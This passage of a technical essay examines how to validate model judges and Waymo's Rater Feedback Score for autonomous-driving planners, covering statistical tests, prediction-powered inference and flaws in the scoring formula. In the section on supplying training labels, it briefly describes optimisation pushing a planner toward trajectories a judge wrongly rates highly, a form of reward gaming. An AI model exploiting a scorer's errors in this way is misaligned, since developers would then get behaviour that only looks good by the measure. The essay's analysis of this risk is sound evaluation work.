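The test needs at least three raters and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one rater at a time and compares how well that rater and the judge each match the remaining raters. Suppose two raters would pass the truck, a third would wait, and the judge would pass. When the third rater is left out, the judge matches both remaining raters and the third rater matches neither, so the judge does better. When either of the other two is left out, that rater and the judge each match one of the remaining raters, so they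 tie.

Over all the items, let $\rho^f$ be the share in which the judge does at least as well as the excluded annotator, and $\rho^h$ the share in which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both. A t-test then checks whether

$$\rho^f>\rho^h-\varepsilon$$

The margin $\varepsilon$ gives the judge some credit for being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. After a correction for multiple tests, the judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

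The margin makes a large difference. Suppose that over 100 scenes the excluded rater does better in 22, the judge does better in 16 and they tie in 62. Against an expert, with a margin of 0.2, the judge wins (p is about 0.01 before the correction). Against a crowd worker, where the margin is smaller, the judge falls well short of winning with the same results. The procedure is stricter than a bare agreement rate, but its threshold still depends on a judgement about how much accuracy a developer should give up to reduce cost. For high-stakes uses, which presumably include driving, Calderon and colleagues suggest requiring the judge to win against more than half of the annotators.

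The test covered ten datasets and six language models, including GPT-4o. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with some style of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, in which experts compare two chatbot conversations. Of the ten datasets, it is the closest to choosing between two trajectories. GPT-4o matched the majority label on 68% of MT-Bench items, slightly above the experts' 66% agreement with one another, but it did not win against any of the three experts. The models are now old, but the result illustrates how a judge can appear to match people on one measure and fail on another.

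Driving data would often fail to meet the test's requirements, because the same people have to label many of the same items. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, dropped that requirement. Their version needs at least three human labels per item, but it doesn't matter who gave them. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, and three human labels for each.
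2. Compute Krippendorff's alpha for these labels, $R_h$.
3. Replace one of the three labels on every item with the judge's and compute alpha again, $R_m$.
4. Repeat this many times (Omar and colleagues use 300 rounds) and check that $R_m-R_h+0.1\,(1-R_h)$ is above zero in at least 95% of the rounds.

The judge must not increase the panel's disagreement by more than 10%. If the human raters have an alpha of 0.5, the mixed panel's alpha must be at least 0.45.

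In simulations with known correct answers, the test accepted 88% of the judges that were better than the simulated humans when given 100 items, and 98% when given 200, while accepting fewer than 5% of those that were worse. Choices between two options need more items because they carry less information than labels with several categories. Across 20 real datasets, none of them about driving, models passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations, and in 95 when each judge used its best prompt. One image dataset had independently known answers. On that dataset, 8 of the 9 model-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as a person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

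Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when the human labels have an alpha of at least 0.2. The margin grows as human raters disagree more, and a judge that answers at random starts to pass once human alpha falls below 0.1.

Raters can also disagree because different groups of them want different things. For example, some like a cautious car and others get impatient with one. In the simulations, a judge that followed the larger group often passed, even though it ignored the smaller one. Omar and colleagues offer two variants of the test for developers who care about the minority. One runs the test separately within each group, which takes three labels per item from every group. The other also fails a judge that makes the panel agree too much, because that hides real differences of opinion.

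These tests need at least three opinions per item. Based on published descriptions, Waymo's ratings and Song and colleagues' labels don't appear to include that many, so they probably couldn't be used. Helou and colleagues collected about 24 votes per pair, which is more than enough.

A judge that passes could still favour one planner. If three raters are each right 76% of the time and their errors are random, their alpha is about 0.27. If the judge that errs in 30% of A's scenes and 18% of B's replaces one of them, alpha is still about 0.27, though the margin would have allowed a drop of 0.07. With enough scenes, this judge would pass easily and then rank the two planners the wrong way round. The tests establish that a judge is about as reliable as a typical rater over the whole set of items, but they weren't designed to detect errors that vary with what a developer wants to compare.

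### Correcting the judge with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference takes a different approach. It accepts that the judge may be biased and uses a small set of human labels to estimate the bias and remove it. Let $Z_j$ be 1 if a rater prefers planner A in scene $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $g_j$ be the judge's answer for the same scene. Raters label $L$ scenes, and the judge labels those and another $U$. In the form that *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives, the estimate of A's true share of wins is

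$$\hat\theta=\frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{j=L+1}^{L+U}g_j+\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\left(Z_j-\lambda g_j\right)$$

With $\lambda=1$, the estimate is the judge's average over the scenes without human labels, plus the average amount by which the raters differed from the judge on the labeled scenes. For the biased judge above, that would be 46.6% plus a correction of about 8.4 points, which recovers the true 55%. With $\lambda=0$, the estimate uses only the human labels. Values in between give the judge partial weight, and for any fixed value the estimate is right on average even if the judge is badly biased.

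Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) tested this correction on several real problems in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. In every one, the confidence interval calculated from model predictions alone missed the true value.

The method has no minimum agreement rate, but a poor judge saves few human labels. If the judge has labelled a very large number of scenes and $\lambda$ has its best value, the variance of the estimate is $1-r^2$ times what the human labels alone would give, where $r$ is the correlation between the judge's answers and the raters'. For the biased judge $r$ is 0.52, so the developer needs about 570 human labels instead of 780. A judge that was right 90% of the time would reduce that to about 280. The 2,900 scenes in the table needed no human labels, but only because the calculation assumed that the errors were random. Without that assumption, the developer needs the 570 human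 labels.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Poulet et al., 2026) gives formulas for the number of human labels such a study needs. These reduce to the ordinary sample-size formulas when the predictions are uninformative.

With very few human labels, the method can do worse than using those labels alone, because it also has to estimate the best $\lambda$ from them. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that for normally distributed data, the method beats human labels alone only if the correlation is at least $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of human labels. This minimum is 0.2 with 27 labels and 0.1 with 102. Win-or-lose labels aren't normally distributed, so the minimum is only a rough guide for driving comparisons, but most judges worth considering should meet it.

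How developers choose scenes for human labelling poses a more serious risk. According to *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), the method normally assumes that the labelled and unlabelled sets are independent and that the labelled set is much smaller. The labelled scenes also have to be typical of the rest. If raters see only difficult scenes, the correction will be right for those scenes and wrong for the others. The method also reproduces any mistakes the raters share, because it estimates what they would have said.

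### A scorer that finds the best trajectory 12% of the time

When a proxy chooses among many candidates, the measure used can determine which proxy looks better. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of a scorer, partly on recordings in which a driver had taken over from the car, and tested them on 15,202 frames of ordinary human driving. In each frame, the scorer chose among 133 candidate trajectories, and a "hit" meant choosing the one closest to what the driver did over the next six seconds.

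| How the trajectory was chosen | Hits | ADE over 6 s |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.86% | 5.001 m |
| By fixed rules | 0.32% | 3.758 m |
| Scorer trained only on paired preferences | 12.65% | 1.734 m |
| Final scorer | 12.12% | 1.564 m |
| Closest candidate available | 100% | 0.327 m |

A 12% agreement rate is low, but it is about 14 times what random choice achieved. Many of the 133 candidates are variations on one another, so a scorer that misses the closest one can still choose a path only a few centimetres from it.

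The scorer trained only on paired preferences has the most hits, but its chosen trajectories are about 11% further from the recorded drive than the final scorer's. Its lead in hits is about 80 frames, from only 154 stretches of driving, and may well be noise. The mismatch between hits and error is clearer for the fixed rules, which hit less often than random choice but have an average error a quarter smaller. Presumably they avoid the most extreme candidates but also slightly penalize whatever the human did.

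The distances matter more to a developer who wants a scorer to avoid bad trajectories. But neither column measures agreement with raters, because the reference is a recorded drive.

### An audit of 200 outputs

In *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train VLMs to explain a driving decision before choosing a trajectory, and use a larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, to judge the explanations. To check the judge, they pooled the outputs of all the methods tested, drew 200 at random and divided them between two human annotators, who didn't know which method had produced each output or what score the judge had given it. They fixed the judge and its prompt before looking at any human labels, so they couldn't adjust the prompt to raise its agreement with them.

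The audit covered two measures. One is whether the explanation's final decision about speed and direction matches what the recorded car did. Human and judge agreed on 92.0% of outputs, with a kappa of 0.84. The other is a score for how well the reasoning follows from what is visible in the scene, on which the rank correlation was 0.78. Huang and colleagues print no confidence intervals, but the sample size is enough to work them out approximately:

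| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matches the recording: agreement rate | 92.0% | 87% to 95% |
| Decision matches the recording: kappa | 0.84 | 0.75 to 0.90 |
| Quality of reasoning: Spearman's ρ | 0.78 | 0.71 to 0.84 |
| Quality of reasoning: scores within 0.125 of each other on a 0-to-1 scale | 88.5% | 83% to 92% |

An agreement rate of 92.0% with a kappa of 0.84 implies chance agreement of about 50%, so always giving the more common answer would probably have matched the annotators only 50% to 60% of the time. Two hundred outputs are plenty to show that the judge is much better than that.

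The task is easier than it may sound, though. For the first measure, the annotator and the judge both knew what the recorded car had done and only had to decide whether a text described the same thing. That is closer to reading comprehension than to judging driving, and Huang and colleagues don't present it as a test of trajectory choice. Each output also had only one human label, so we don't know how often two annotators would have agreed. If they would have agreed on 99% of these decisions, 92% is a bit disappointing.

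Pooling the methods also makes it hard to detect bias in the judge. Four of the tested models had learned by imitating answers from Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which also graded them, and three of those four received by far the highest reasoning scores among the variants built on the same base model. Their reasoning may be better, or the judge may favour text that resembles its own, and a pooled audit can't distinguish between these explanations. Pooling good and bad methods also tends to raise a rank correlation, since outputs that differ a lot are easier to order. The 200 outputs were too few to break down by method, so the audit needs a larger sample with a fixed number from every method.

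Research on robot arms sometimes accepts much lower agreement. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM to judge robot task videos and compared its judgments with human ratings of 1,000 examples. They describe a rank correlation of 0.50 as the conventional threshold for a strong correlation. Their model reached 0.42 when it scored items one at a time and 0.55 when it compared two. The 95% interval for the latter is about 0.50 to 0.59, so this result only just meets the threshold.

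The 0.50 threshold is a convention for describing correlations and is unrelated to the judge's purpose. In a balanced two-way choice, it corresponds to about 75% agreement. The biased judge that ranked the planners in the wrong order had a correlation of 0.52 with the raters, so it would have met the threshold.

The difference between 0.42 and 0.55 also shows that an audit applies only to the kind of output it tested. The same model's scores and direct comparisons agreed only 72% of the time. A developer who validates a judge on pairs of trajectories and then uses its scores for individual trajectories is using unvalidated scores.

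### What each use requires

An overall agreement rate of 76% or even lower is sufficient for ranking planners if there are enough scenes, but the developer has to show that the judge's errors don't favour one planner. The closer the planners are, the smaller any imbalance must be. If raters prefer one planner in 55% of scenes and the other in 45%, and the judge is right about three quarters of the time, its error rates on those two groups of scenes must differ by less than about 5 points. Showing this directly takes many human labels. Those labels are usually better used for prediction-powered inference, which corrects the imbalance without requiring proof that it is small.

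When bad driving is rare, a judge can agree with human raters on most scenes and still be wrong about most of the ones it flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 scenes contain bad driving, and a judge catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the good ones. It flags 1,080 scenes, of which only 90 are bad. Its agreement rate is 90% and its kappa is 0.14, while a judge that always answered "good" would agree 99% of the time. The first judge is still quite useful if people review everything it flags, since they watch 1,080 scenes instead of 10,000, but it would be a poor choice for blocking a software release automatically.

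Here the developer should report the share of bad scenes that the judge misses and the number of false alarms. A random audit measures misses poorly, because 200 random scenes would contain about two bad ones. The developer has to collect many bad scenes deliberately, because a judge that catches all of 30 could still be missing nearly 10% of bad scenes overall.

A judge trained only on pairwise choices has a further problem with this task. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics behind training on preferences, explain the standard Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers option 1 to option 2 is

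$$P(1\succ2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores to be learned. Only the difference between the scores affects the choice, so adding 5 to every score would fit the data equally well. Pairwise labels can establish that braking late is better than crashing. They can't establish that braking late is acceptable, and a cut-off for bad driving needs labels that do.

Supplying training labels is the most demanding use, and training also changes the trajectories the judge has to score. An agreement rate measures the judge's performance only on the audited trajectories. Training a planner for a high score will push it towards trajectories the judge rates highly, including any it rates highly by mistake. Liu and colleagues describe this risk for language models, where a common precaution is to penalise the trained model for moving too far from its starting point.

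In driving, Ren and colleagues replaced a recorded trajectory as the training target only in the six seconds before a driver took over, and only when their scorer rated another candidate clearly higher. This extra training increased the planner's success rate in 587 simulated scenarios from 70.9% to 81.6%. When they instead trained the planner directly to raise its score from a frozen scorer, it succeeded in 77.3%. Both methods improved the planner, so a scorer with a hit rate of 12% can still provide useful labels. Ren and colleagues suggest that direct training may have shifted the planner's trajectories away from the ones the scorer had learned from. If that is right, a single audit before training isn't enough, and raters also need to label trajectories from the partly trained planner.

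## The Rater Feedback Score and its validation

Going back to raters every time a planner changes is expensive. Waymo's RFS avoids this by using a formula to score any new trajectory from the three existing ratings for each scene. The result is valid only if the raters' scores are sound and a trajectory near a rated one deserves roughly the same score.

### The formula

RFS depends only on the car's position 3 and 5 seconds into the plan. Each rated trajectory has a rectangular trust region around its position at each of those times. The region extends 4 metres ahead and behind and 1 metre to either side at 3 seconds, and 7.2 metres ahead and behind and 1.8 metres to either side at 5 seconds.

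The region is smaller at low speeds. If the rated trajectory starts at $v$ metres per second, Waymo multiplies these thresholds by

$$\text{scale}(v)=\begin{cases}0.5, & v<1.4\\[2pt] 0.5+0.5\times\dfrac{v-1.4}{11-1.4}, & 1.4\le v<11\\[2pt] 1, & v\ge 11\end{cases}$$

which gives regions of these sizes:

| Starting speed | Scale | At 3 s: ahead or behind / to either side | At 5 s: ahead or behind / to either side |
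|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 m/s | 0.50 | 2.0 m / 0.5 m | 3.6 m / 0.9 m |
| 5 m/s | 0.69 | 2.8 m / 0.7 m | 5.0 m / 1.2 m |
| 8 m/s | 0.84 | 3.4 m / 0.8 m | 6.1 m / 1.5 m |
| 11 m/s or more | 1.00 | 4.0 m / 1.0 m | 7.2 m / 1.8 m |

The next step is to divide the prediction's error in each direction by the threshold for that direction and keep the larger result. For rated trajectory $i$ at time $t$, call this

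$$d_i(t)=\max\left\{\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\ \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right\}$$

where $\Delta$ is the error in metres, $\tau$ is the scaled threshold, and the subscripts stand for longitudinal (along the road) and lateral (across it). If the rater gave trajectory $i$ a score of $r_i$, the prediction earns

$$s_i(t)=r_i\times0.1^{\max\{d_i(t)-1,\ 0\}}$$

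from it. Inside the trust region that is the full rating. Outside, the score shrinks tenfold for every further threshold's worth of error.

Xu and colleagues take the best of the three scores at each time, average the two times, and raise anything below 4 to 4:

$$\text{RFS}=\max\left\{4,\ \frac{\max_i s_i(3)+\max_i s_i(5)}{2}\right\}$$

A planner's overall score is the mean of its average scores in 11 types of scenario, such as roadworks and cut-ins, so a scene from a small category counts for more than one from a large one.

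The decay is steep enough that RFS comes close to a pass-or-fail test for each rated trajectory. Against a trajectory rated 10, a prediction's score falls to 4 once its error reaches 1.4 times the threshold at both times. For a car travelling at 11 metres per second, that means an error of 5.6 metres at 3 seconds, where the threshold is 4 metres.

### A worked example

A car approaches the stopped delivery truck at 8 metres per second. The rater gives a 9 to one trajectory, in which the car moves out and passes at a steady speed. The planner under test follows the same line past the truck but slows to just over 6 metres per second. It is 5 metres behind the rated trajectory at 3 seconds and 8 metres behind at 5 seconds.

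The scale at 8 metres per second is 0.844, so the longitudinal thresholds are 3.375 metres and 6.075 metres. The two scores are

$$s(3)=9\times0.1^{\,5/3.375-1}=9\times0.1^{\,0.481}\approx3.0$$

$$s(5)=9\times0.1^{\,8/6.075-1}=9\times0.1^{\,0.317}\approx4.3$$

Their average is about 3.7, which the floor raises to 4. If no other rated trajectory is close, a planner that passes a truck somewhat cautiously gets the lowest possible score.

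Now suppose that one of the other rated trajectories also slows down while passing, and the planner's path matches it. The rater gave that trajectory an 8, taking off one point for unnecessary braking and another for hesitation. The planner now scores 8 at both times, so its RFS is 8. Its driving hasn't changed, but its score has doubled because the rater happened to include a slower pass among the three trajectories.

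If the matching trajectory were rated 2 instead, perhaps because it forced an oncoming cyclist off the road, the RFS would still be 4.

### Differences between the published versions

Waymo's challenge page, *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, describes a slightly different rule. The rule matches each prediction to the closest rated trajectory, with distance measured in thresholds, and uses only that trajectory's rating. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same rule. Its planner, also called Poutine, came first in the 2025 challenge.

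The maximum can never be lower than the closest trajectory's score, and it can be much higher. Suppose the slower pass in the example is rated 5, and a planner's path runs between the two passes, 3 metres behind the faster one at 3 seconds and 5 metres behind it at 5 seconds. The path is inside both trust regions but closer to the slower pass, so it scores 9 under the paper's rule and 5 under the challenge page's rule. Such overlaps are probably common, since two trajectories that start at 8 metres per second can end up 12 metres apart along the road and their trust regions will still touch.

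It is also unclear which predictions the floor applies to. On the challenge page, Waymo applies it to predictions outside the trust regions. Taken literally, this rule would give a plan that matches a trajectory rated 2 a score of 2, which is lower than the score of a plan that matches no trajectory. Rowe and colleagues give the range of RFS as 4 to 10, which fits the paper's version, where the floor applies to all predictions.

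*NTR* (2026), which introduces another planner, describes applying the floor to the score at each time before averaging. This barely changes the worked example, which scores 4.2 instead of 4. But a plan that matches a trajectory rated 10 at 3 seconds and is far from every rated trajectory at 5 seconds would score 7 instead of 5. Waymo's server presumably scores all submissions the same way, so none of this affects the order of the leaderboard. It matters, though, to anyone who computes RFS from a written description and compares the result with published scores.

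### What the score leaves out

Because of the floor, a planner gets 4 whether it copies a trajectory the rater rated very low or does something no rater considered. RFS is a poor tool for finding the worst driving because it raises any rating below 4 to 4.

It also penalises sensible plans that don't resemble any of the three rated trajectories. If the rated trajectories in the truck scene are two ways of waiting and one crash, a planner that passes safely gets the same 4 as one that drives into an oncoming car. Xu and colleagues show a real scene in which the rated trajectories either follow the lane or change lanes, and the planner drives fast between them and gets the minimum score of 4. Straddling two lanes at speed may well deserve a low score, but a good plan in the same place would also have received 4.

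Inside a trust region the problem is the opposite, because dangerous differences do not lower the score. In the rating example, one trajectory brakes late, stops one metre behind the truck and scores 6. A planner that follows it but brakes 0.6 seconds later hits the truck at about 4 metres per second, or 15 km/h. A planned trajectory can continue through the truck, and if this one kept braking it would be 1.25 metres ahead of the rated trajectory at 3 seconds and 3 metres ahead at 5 seconds. Both errors are well inside the region, so the crash also scores 6.

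Waymo says the region is so long because cameras measure depth imprecisely. That's a fair reason not to expect centimetre accuracy from a camera-only planner, but a collision with the truck is just as serious whatever sensors the car uses. The exponential decay depends only on distance, so swerving out of a region away from a pedestrian lowers the score as much as swerving the same distance towards one. *FROST-Drive* (2026), another planner paper, nevertheless describes the decay as a strong emphasis on safety.

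The score also doesn't measure what happens before or between the two moments, so a planner that clips the kerb at 2 seconds and is back on course by 3 loses no points. Because the paper's rule takes the maximum separately at each time, a plan could in principle earn its points from one manoeuvre at 3 seconds and from a different one at 5.

### Waymo's tests of the score

Xu and colleagues began by checking that RFS rises when a planner gets features that ought to help. They took a simplified driving model built on Google's Gemini and added three improvements in turn:

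| Planner | RFS |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.14 |
| + training on WOD-E2E | 7.22 |
| + images from several cameras | 7.30 |
| + several sampled answers per scene | 7.39 |

The order is as expected, which is mildly reassuring. But the steps are small, and the paper gives neither the number of test scenes nor any measure of uncertainty. If scene scores have a standard deviation of about 2 points, which is plausible on a scale from 4 to 10, an average over 1,505 scenes (the size of the official test set) has a standard error of about 0.05. Each step of 0.08 or 0.09 could then be partly due to chance, though chance probably doesn't explain the whole rise of 0.25. The larger limitation is that almost any sensible measure would pass this test. ADE might also have improved at every step, but the paper doesn't report whether it did.

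In a more informative test, reported in the supplement, Xu and colleagues made a car follow the rated trajectories in Waymax, Waymo's driving simulator, while other road users reacted to it. The trajectory with the best RFS was also the best on closed-loop measures, including collisions, leaving the road and progress, in 82% of cases, compared with 51% for the trajectory with the best ADE.

If each scene has three trajectories and one clear winner, guessing would be right a third of the time, and chance-corrected agreement would be about 0.73 for RFS and 0.27 for ADE. If two of the three often tied for best and either counted as correct, guessing would be right up to two thirds of the time, and 82% would be much less impressive. The supplement doesn't give the rule for ties, the method for combining the closed-loop measures or the number of scenes. It reports p-values, below 0.001 for RFS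 and 0.015 for ADE, but without the sample size they don't help much in judging how strong the agreement is.

A more basic problem is that the simulated car followed the rated trajectories themselves. Each of these is at the exact centre of its own trust region, so its RFS is the rater's score for it, or the score of a nearby trajectory that was rated higher. The experiment therefore tests whether raters can pick the trajectory that does best in simulation, not whether the formula that extends their scores to new trajectories works. Every planner on the leaderboard depends on that formula. Xu and colleagues conclude that RFS is a reliable proxy for closed-loop safety, but for planners' own output this conclusion goes well beyond what the experiment tested.

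The 82% figure is decent evidence for the raters' judgments, but the way they chose the three trajectories probably made the best one easy to spot, and their rubric overlaps with what the simulator measures, such as collisions and progress. The raters judged against a fixed recording, whereas road users in Waymax reacted to the car, so it counts in the raters' favour that their choices mostly held up.

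A direct test of the formula would take relatively little work. Raters could score a few hundred trajectories produced by planners, and Waymo could compare those scores with their RFS. Including trajectories just inside and just outside the trust regions would show whether the thresholds are about right.

### RFS compared with ADE

Across 19 submissions to the leaderboard, Xu and colleagues found only a mild correlation between RFS and ADE. The planner WayNet had one of the best ADEs, at 2.8 metres, but a much lower RFS than most. HMVLM had a worse ADE than many others but an RFS near the top. Xu and colleagues take this as confirmation that RFS is needed.

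The divergence shows only that the two measures differ. A score made of random numbers would also have diverged from ADE. To decide which measure is right about WayNet, someone would have to look at WayNet's driving or test it in closed loop.

On the leaderboard, moreover, ADE isn't independent of the raters. The challenge page defines it as the distance to the highest-rated trajectory and not to the recorded drive. If the 19 submissions used this version, the comparison is between two ways of using the same ratings, and a planner that copied the top trajectory would do perfectly on ADE and as well as possible on RFS. (In the Waymax experiment, ADE must mean distance to the recorded drive, because the challenge's version would always have picked the raters' favourite.)

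RFS also doesn't change when a trajectory improves within a trust region. In *NativeDrive* (2026), switching from one version of a planner to another reduced the five-second ADE by about a third of a metre but raised RFS by only 0.06 on the validation scenes and 0.11 on the test scenes. These small gains are consistent with much of the improvement happening inside the regions. This insensitivity may be desirable, since few people would care whether a car passes a truck 30 centimetres further along.

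Both measures share a weakness that comes from open-loop testing. In *MTR-VP*, Keskar, Trivedi and Greer (2025) tested a planner on WOD-E2E with blank images in place of the camera views, and its ADE hardly changed. They attribute this to the way their planner combined images with the car's past movement, but the result still shows that a planner can ignore the cameras with little effect on its ADE. RFS might detect this better, because the scenes are full of hazards that only the cameras show. However, the rating procedure allows the past movement to include the start of the original car's response. Scoring a planner without camera input on RFS would provide a useful trivial baseline, which Xu and colleagues' series of improvements doesn't include.

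### People's opinions of planners' own trajectories

The closest thing to a direct test comes from critics of RFS. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) selected 151 WOD-E2E validation scenes and compared planners' trajectories with the recorded drive. Annotators judged only whether the planner's trajectory added any threat that the recorded drive had avoided. A further, partly automated review sorted the threats into 32 types.

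In the highest band of RFS, 40% of trajectories added a threat, compared with 51% to 65% of all trajectories, depending on the planner. A high RFS is therefore associated with safer driving, but only modestly. If the ten bands were of equal size, each would contain only about 15 scenes per planner, so the 40% figure is imprecise.

"Threat" is a broad category here, because annotators were asked to include possible future risks and the 32 types cover low-quality driving as well as danger. Threats in the collision group appeared in 9% to 17% of trajectories. Three researchers on the project agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement among several raters) of 0.71, excluding scenes marked as unsure. Two outside annotators, who had not had the same training, were less consistent.

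The appendix to the paper shows three bad plans that each received a perfect 10. In one scene, the recorded car yields to a cyclist and the planner doesn't. In another, the recorded car stays still for five seconds while the planner creeps into an intersection. In both scenes, the planner was following a trajectory that Waymo's rater had scored 10, so the formula worked as intended and the disagreement is between Waymo's rater and the later annotators. The formula seems to be at fault only in the third scene, where the top-rated trajectory turns left and a plan that heads for the edge of the road still falls inside its trust regions. Better thresholds would fix only this third case.

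Sun, Zheng and colleagues also argue that a good measure should rate the same scenes as difficult for different planners. They compared their rebuilt version of Poutine with another planner, RAP. The last column below gives the overlap expected if each planner's difficult scenes were drawn at random from the 151.

| Scenes compared | Share of RAP's scenes that were also Poutine's | Expected by chance |
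|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% by RFS | 25% | 11% |
| Worst 10% by five-second ADE | 56% | 11% |
| Worst half by RFS | 70% | 50% |
| Worst half by five-second ADE | 61% | 50% |
| Scenes with an added threat | 73% | 53% |

RFS does badly on the worst 10% of scenes, with 4 of 16 shared against 9 for ADE, although that is a gap of only five scenes. The floor may be partly responsible, because if more than 16 scenes have the minimum score of 4, the choice of which ones count as the worst is arbitrary. RFS does better than ADE on the worst half.

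Much of the 73% overlap for added threats would be expected by chance, because threats appeared in 80 of Poutine's scenes and 63 of RAP's. The overlap is 20 points above chance, about the same margin as for the worst half by RFS. The premise that a good measure should pick out the same scenes for both planners is also debatable, since two planners can have different weaknesses and a good measure should reveal them.

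For ranking planners, the same study is kinder to RFS than its conclusions suggest:

| Planner | RFS on the official benchmark | Five-second ADE, 151 scenes | Trajectories without an added threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine (rebuilt) | 7.89 | 2.44 m | 35% |
| VMA, the team's own planner | 8.06 | 2.46 m | 47% |
| RAP | 8.04 | 2.62 m | 49% |

RFS ranks Poutine last, as the annotators do, but scores the other two planners too closely to distinguish them meaningfully. ADE reverses the annotators' order. However, three planners are far too few to validate a ranking.

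### Rules, ratings and cost

Waymo argues that RFS suits the rare scenes in WOD-E2E better than rule-based scores do. PDMS, the predecessor of EPDMS, needs the position and future path of every object the car might hit, and Xu and colleagues point out that nobody can annotate a flock of birds that precisely. PDMS also penalises leaving the road, even to avoid a crash, and gives weight to comfort even when the car should brake as hard as possible for a falling scooter. Human raters can take these circumstances into account.

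This is a strong argument for asking people, but a weaker one for RFS, because the formula doesn't account for the birds either. If the rated trajectory stops just short of the flock, a new plan that stops 3 metres later may get the same score. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the Waymax experiment, which validates the raters against rules about collisions and leaving the road. The agreement rate doesn't show who was right in the 18% of cases where the raters and the rules disagreed. The raters may have been right and the rules wrong, which is what Waymo says happens in such scenes.

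Song and colleagues also objected that RFS doesn't scale well because people have to annotate every scene, and that without a public rubric it was unclear how a 7 differed from an 8. Waymo has since published the rubric, which makes a single rating easier to interpret. An average RFS is still ambiguous, because a planner that averages 7 may have matched a decent trajectory in every scene, or matched a perfect one in half of them and nothing in the rest.

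Whether the objection about annotation effort holds depends on how many planners there are to test. Sun, Zheng and colleagues' annotators needed only about 5 to 7 seconds per trajectory, so one person could label all 151 scenes in less than 20 minutes. Waymo's rating procedure surely takes much longer, but its scores can be reused for every later planner, whereas each new planner needs new threat labels. A team comparing a handful of planners would probably do better to ask people about the trajectories directly. For a public leaderboard with unlimited entrants, some form of reusable rating is hard to avoid.

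### Scores in late 2026

According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, the company is not holding a formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboard remains open. Entrants can submit up to six times every 30 days. The highest published score is 8.135, from *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026), which adjusts how strongly the written reasoning of an existing driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, influences its trajectory. The previous best was 8.079, from *DriveMA* (2026).

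| Source of the trajectories | RFS, validation scenes | RFS, hidden test scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, not trained for driving | 5.40 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, not trained for driving | 5.59 | – |
| NativeDrive-C | 7.95 | 7.86 |
| Poutine-Base | 8.12 | 7.91 |
| Poutine | – | 7.99 |
| RAP | – | 8.04 |
| NTR (ensemble) | – | 8.05 |
| DriveMA-4B | – | 8.08 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with adjusted reasoning | 8.30 (358 scenes) | 8.14 |
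| The recorded drive | 8.13 | – |

The general-purpose Qwen models, which serve as a lower baseline, score well above 4 without any training on driving, so the useful part of the scale is narrower than its full range.

The last row comes from Rowe and colleagues, who scored the recorded drives as if a planner had produced them. The drives were mostly without incident, yet they average only 8.13. In some scenes no rated trajectory earned a 10, which caps the score any trajectory can get. In others the recorded car may have driven imperfectly, or done something reasonable that was not among the three rated trajectories. How much each of these lowers the average isn't known. It would be worth finding out, because the share of recorded drives that get the minimum score is a rough measure of how often RFS wrongly penalises acceptable driving.

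Alpamayo scored an RFS of 8.30 on most of the validation scenes, higher than the recorded drives' 8.13 on all of them. This does not establish that Alpamayo drives better than the people and software in the recordings, because annotators found an added threat in about half of the trajectories from VMA and RAP, which have nearly the same RFS as the recorded drives.

The top scores are too close to rank reliably. With a standard error of about 0.05, the 0.056 gap between Alpamayo and DriveMA could easily be chance. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* reports its score to six decimal places, which is more precision than that error supports. Scores differ much more between types of scene. DriveMA's smaller version averages 8.06 overall but 7.25 on Spotlight, a set of scenes Waymo hand-picked for their difficulty.

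## A vision-language model choosing among twelve trajectories

Waymo designed RFS to grade planners, but it can also grade a model judge. If the judge picks one of several trajectories that a planner proposes for a scene, the average RFS of its picks indicates how close they come to driving that raters liked. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026), in *VL-DPO*, ran this test on Google's general-purpose VLM Gemini 2.5 Pro and then trained the planner on its picks. They conclude that the VLM's selection is "a high-quality proxy for human preference". (Their lead author, Zhefan Xu of Carnegie Mellon University, is not the Runsheng Xu who led the WOD-E2E paper. The other authors work at Waymo.)

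### What the VLM sees

The planner follows the design of MotionLM, a Waymo model that builds a trajectory out of small movements, as a language model builds a sentence out of words. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues first trained the planner on a large internal dataset to imitate recorded driving. Its inputs are the road layout, the traffic lights and the past movements of other road users. It samples many possible futures from these inputs and condenses them into twelve candidate trajectories. It can also compute the probability it assigns to any trajectory, which the training method needs.

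The planner receives no camera images. In the scene with the delivery truck, its inputs would include a large stationary object in the lane but not the hazard lights or the person unloading boxes. A VLM that receives the images could use those clues to choose between waiting and passing.

For each scene, the VLM receives a panorama from the three front cameras, both for the current moment and for four earlier moments one second apart. It also receives twelve overhead plots, each with one candidate trajectory drawn among the surrounding traffic, and a line of text with the car's speed and route instruction. It has had no extra training for the task. The prompt asks it to:

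1. describe the road, the weather and the time of day;
2. locate the objects that matter;
3. explain how each one relates to the others and to the scene;
4. predict what the moving ones will do;
5. list the risks;
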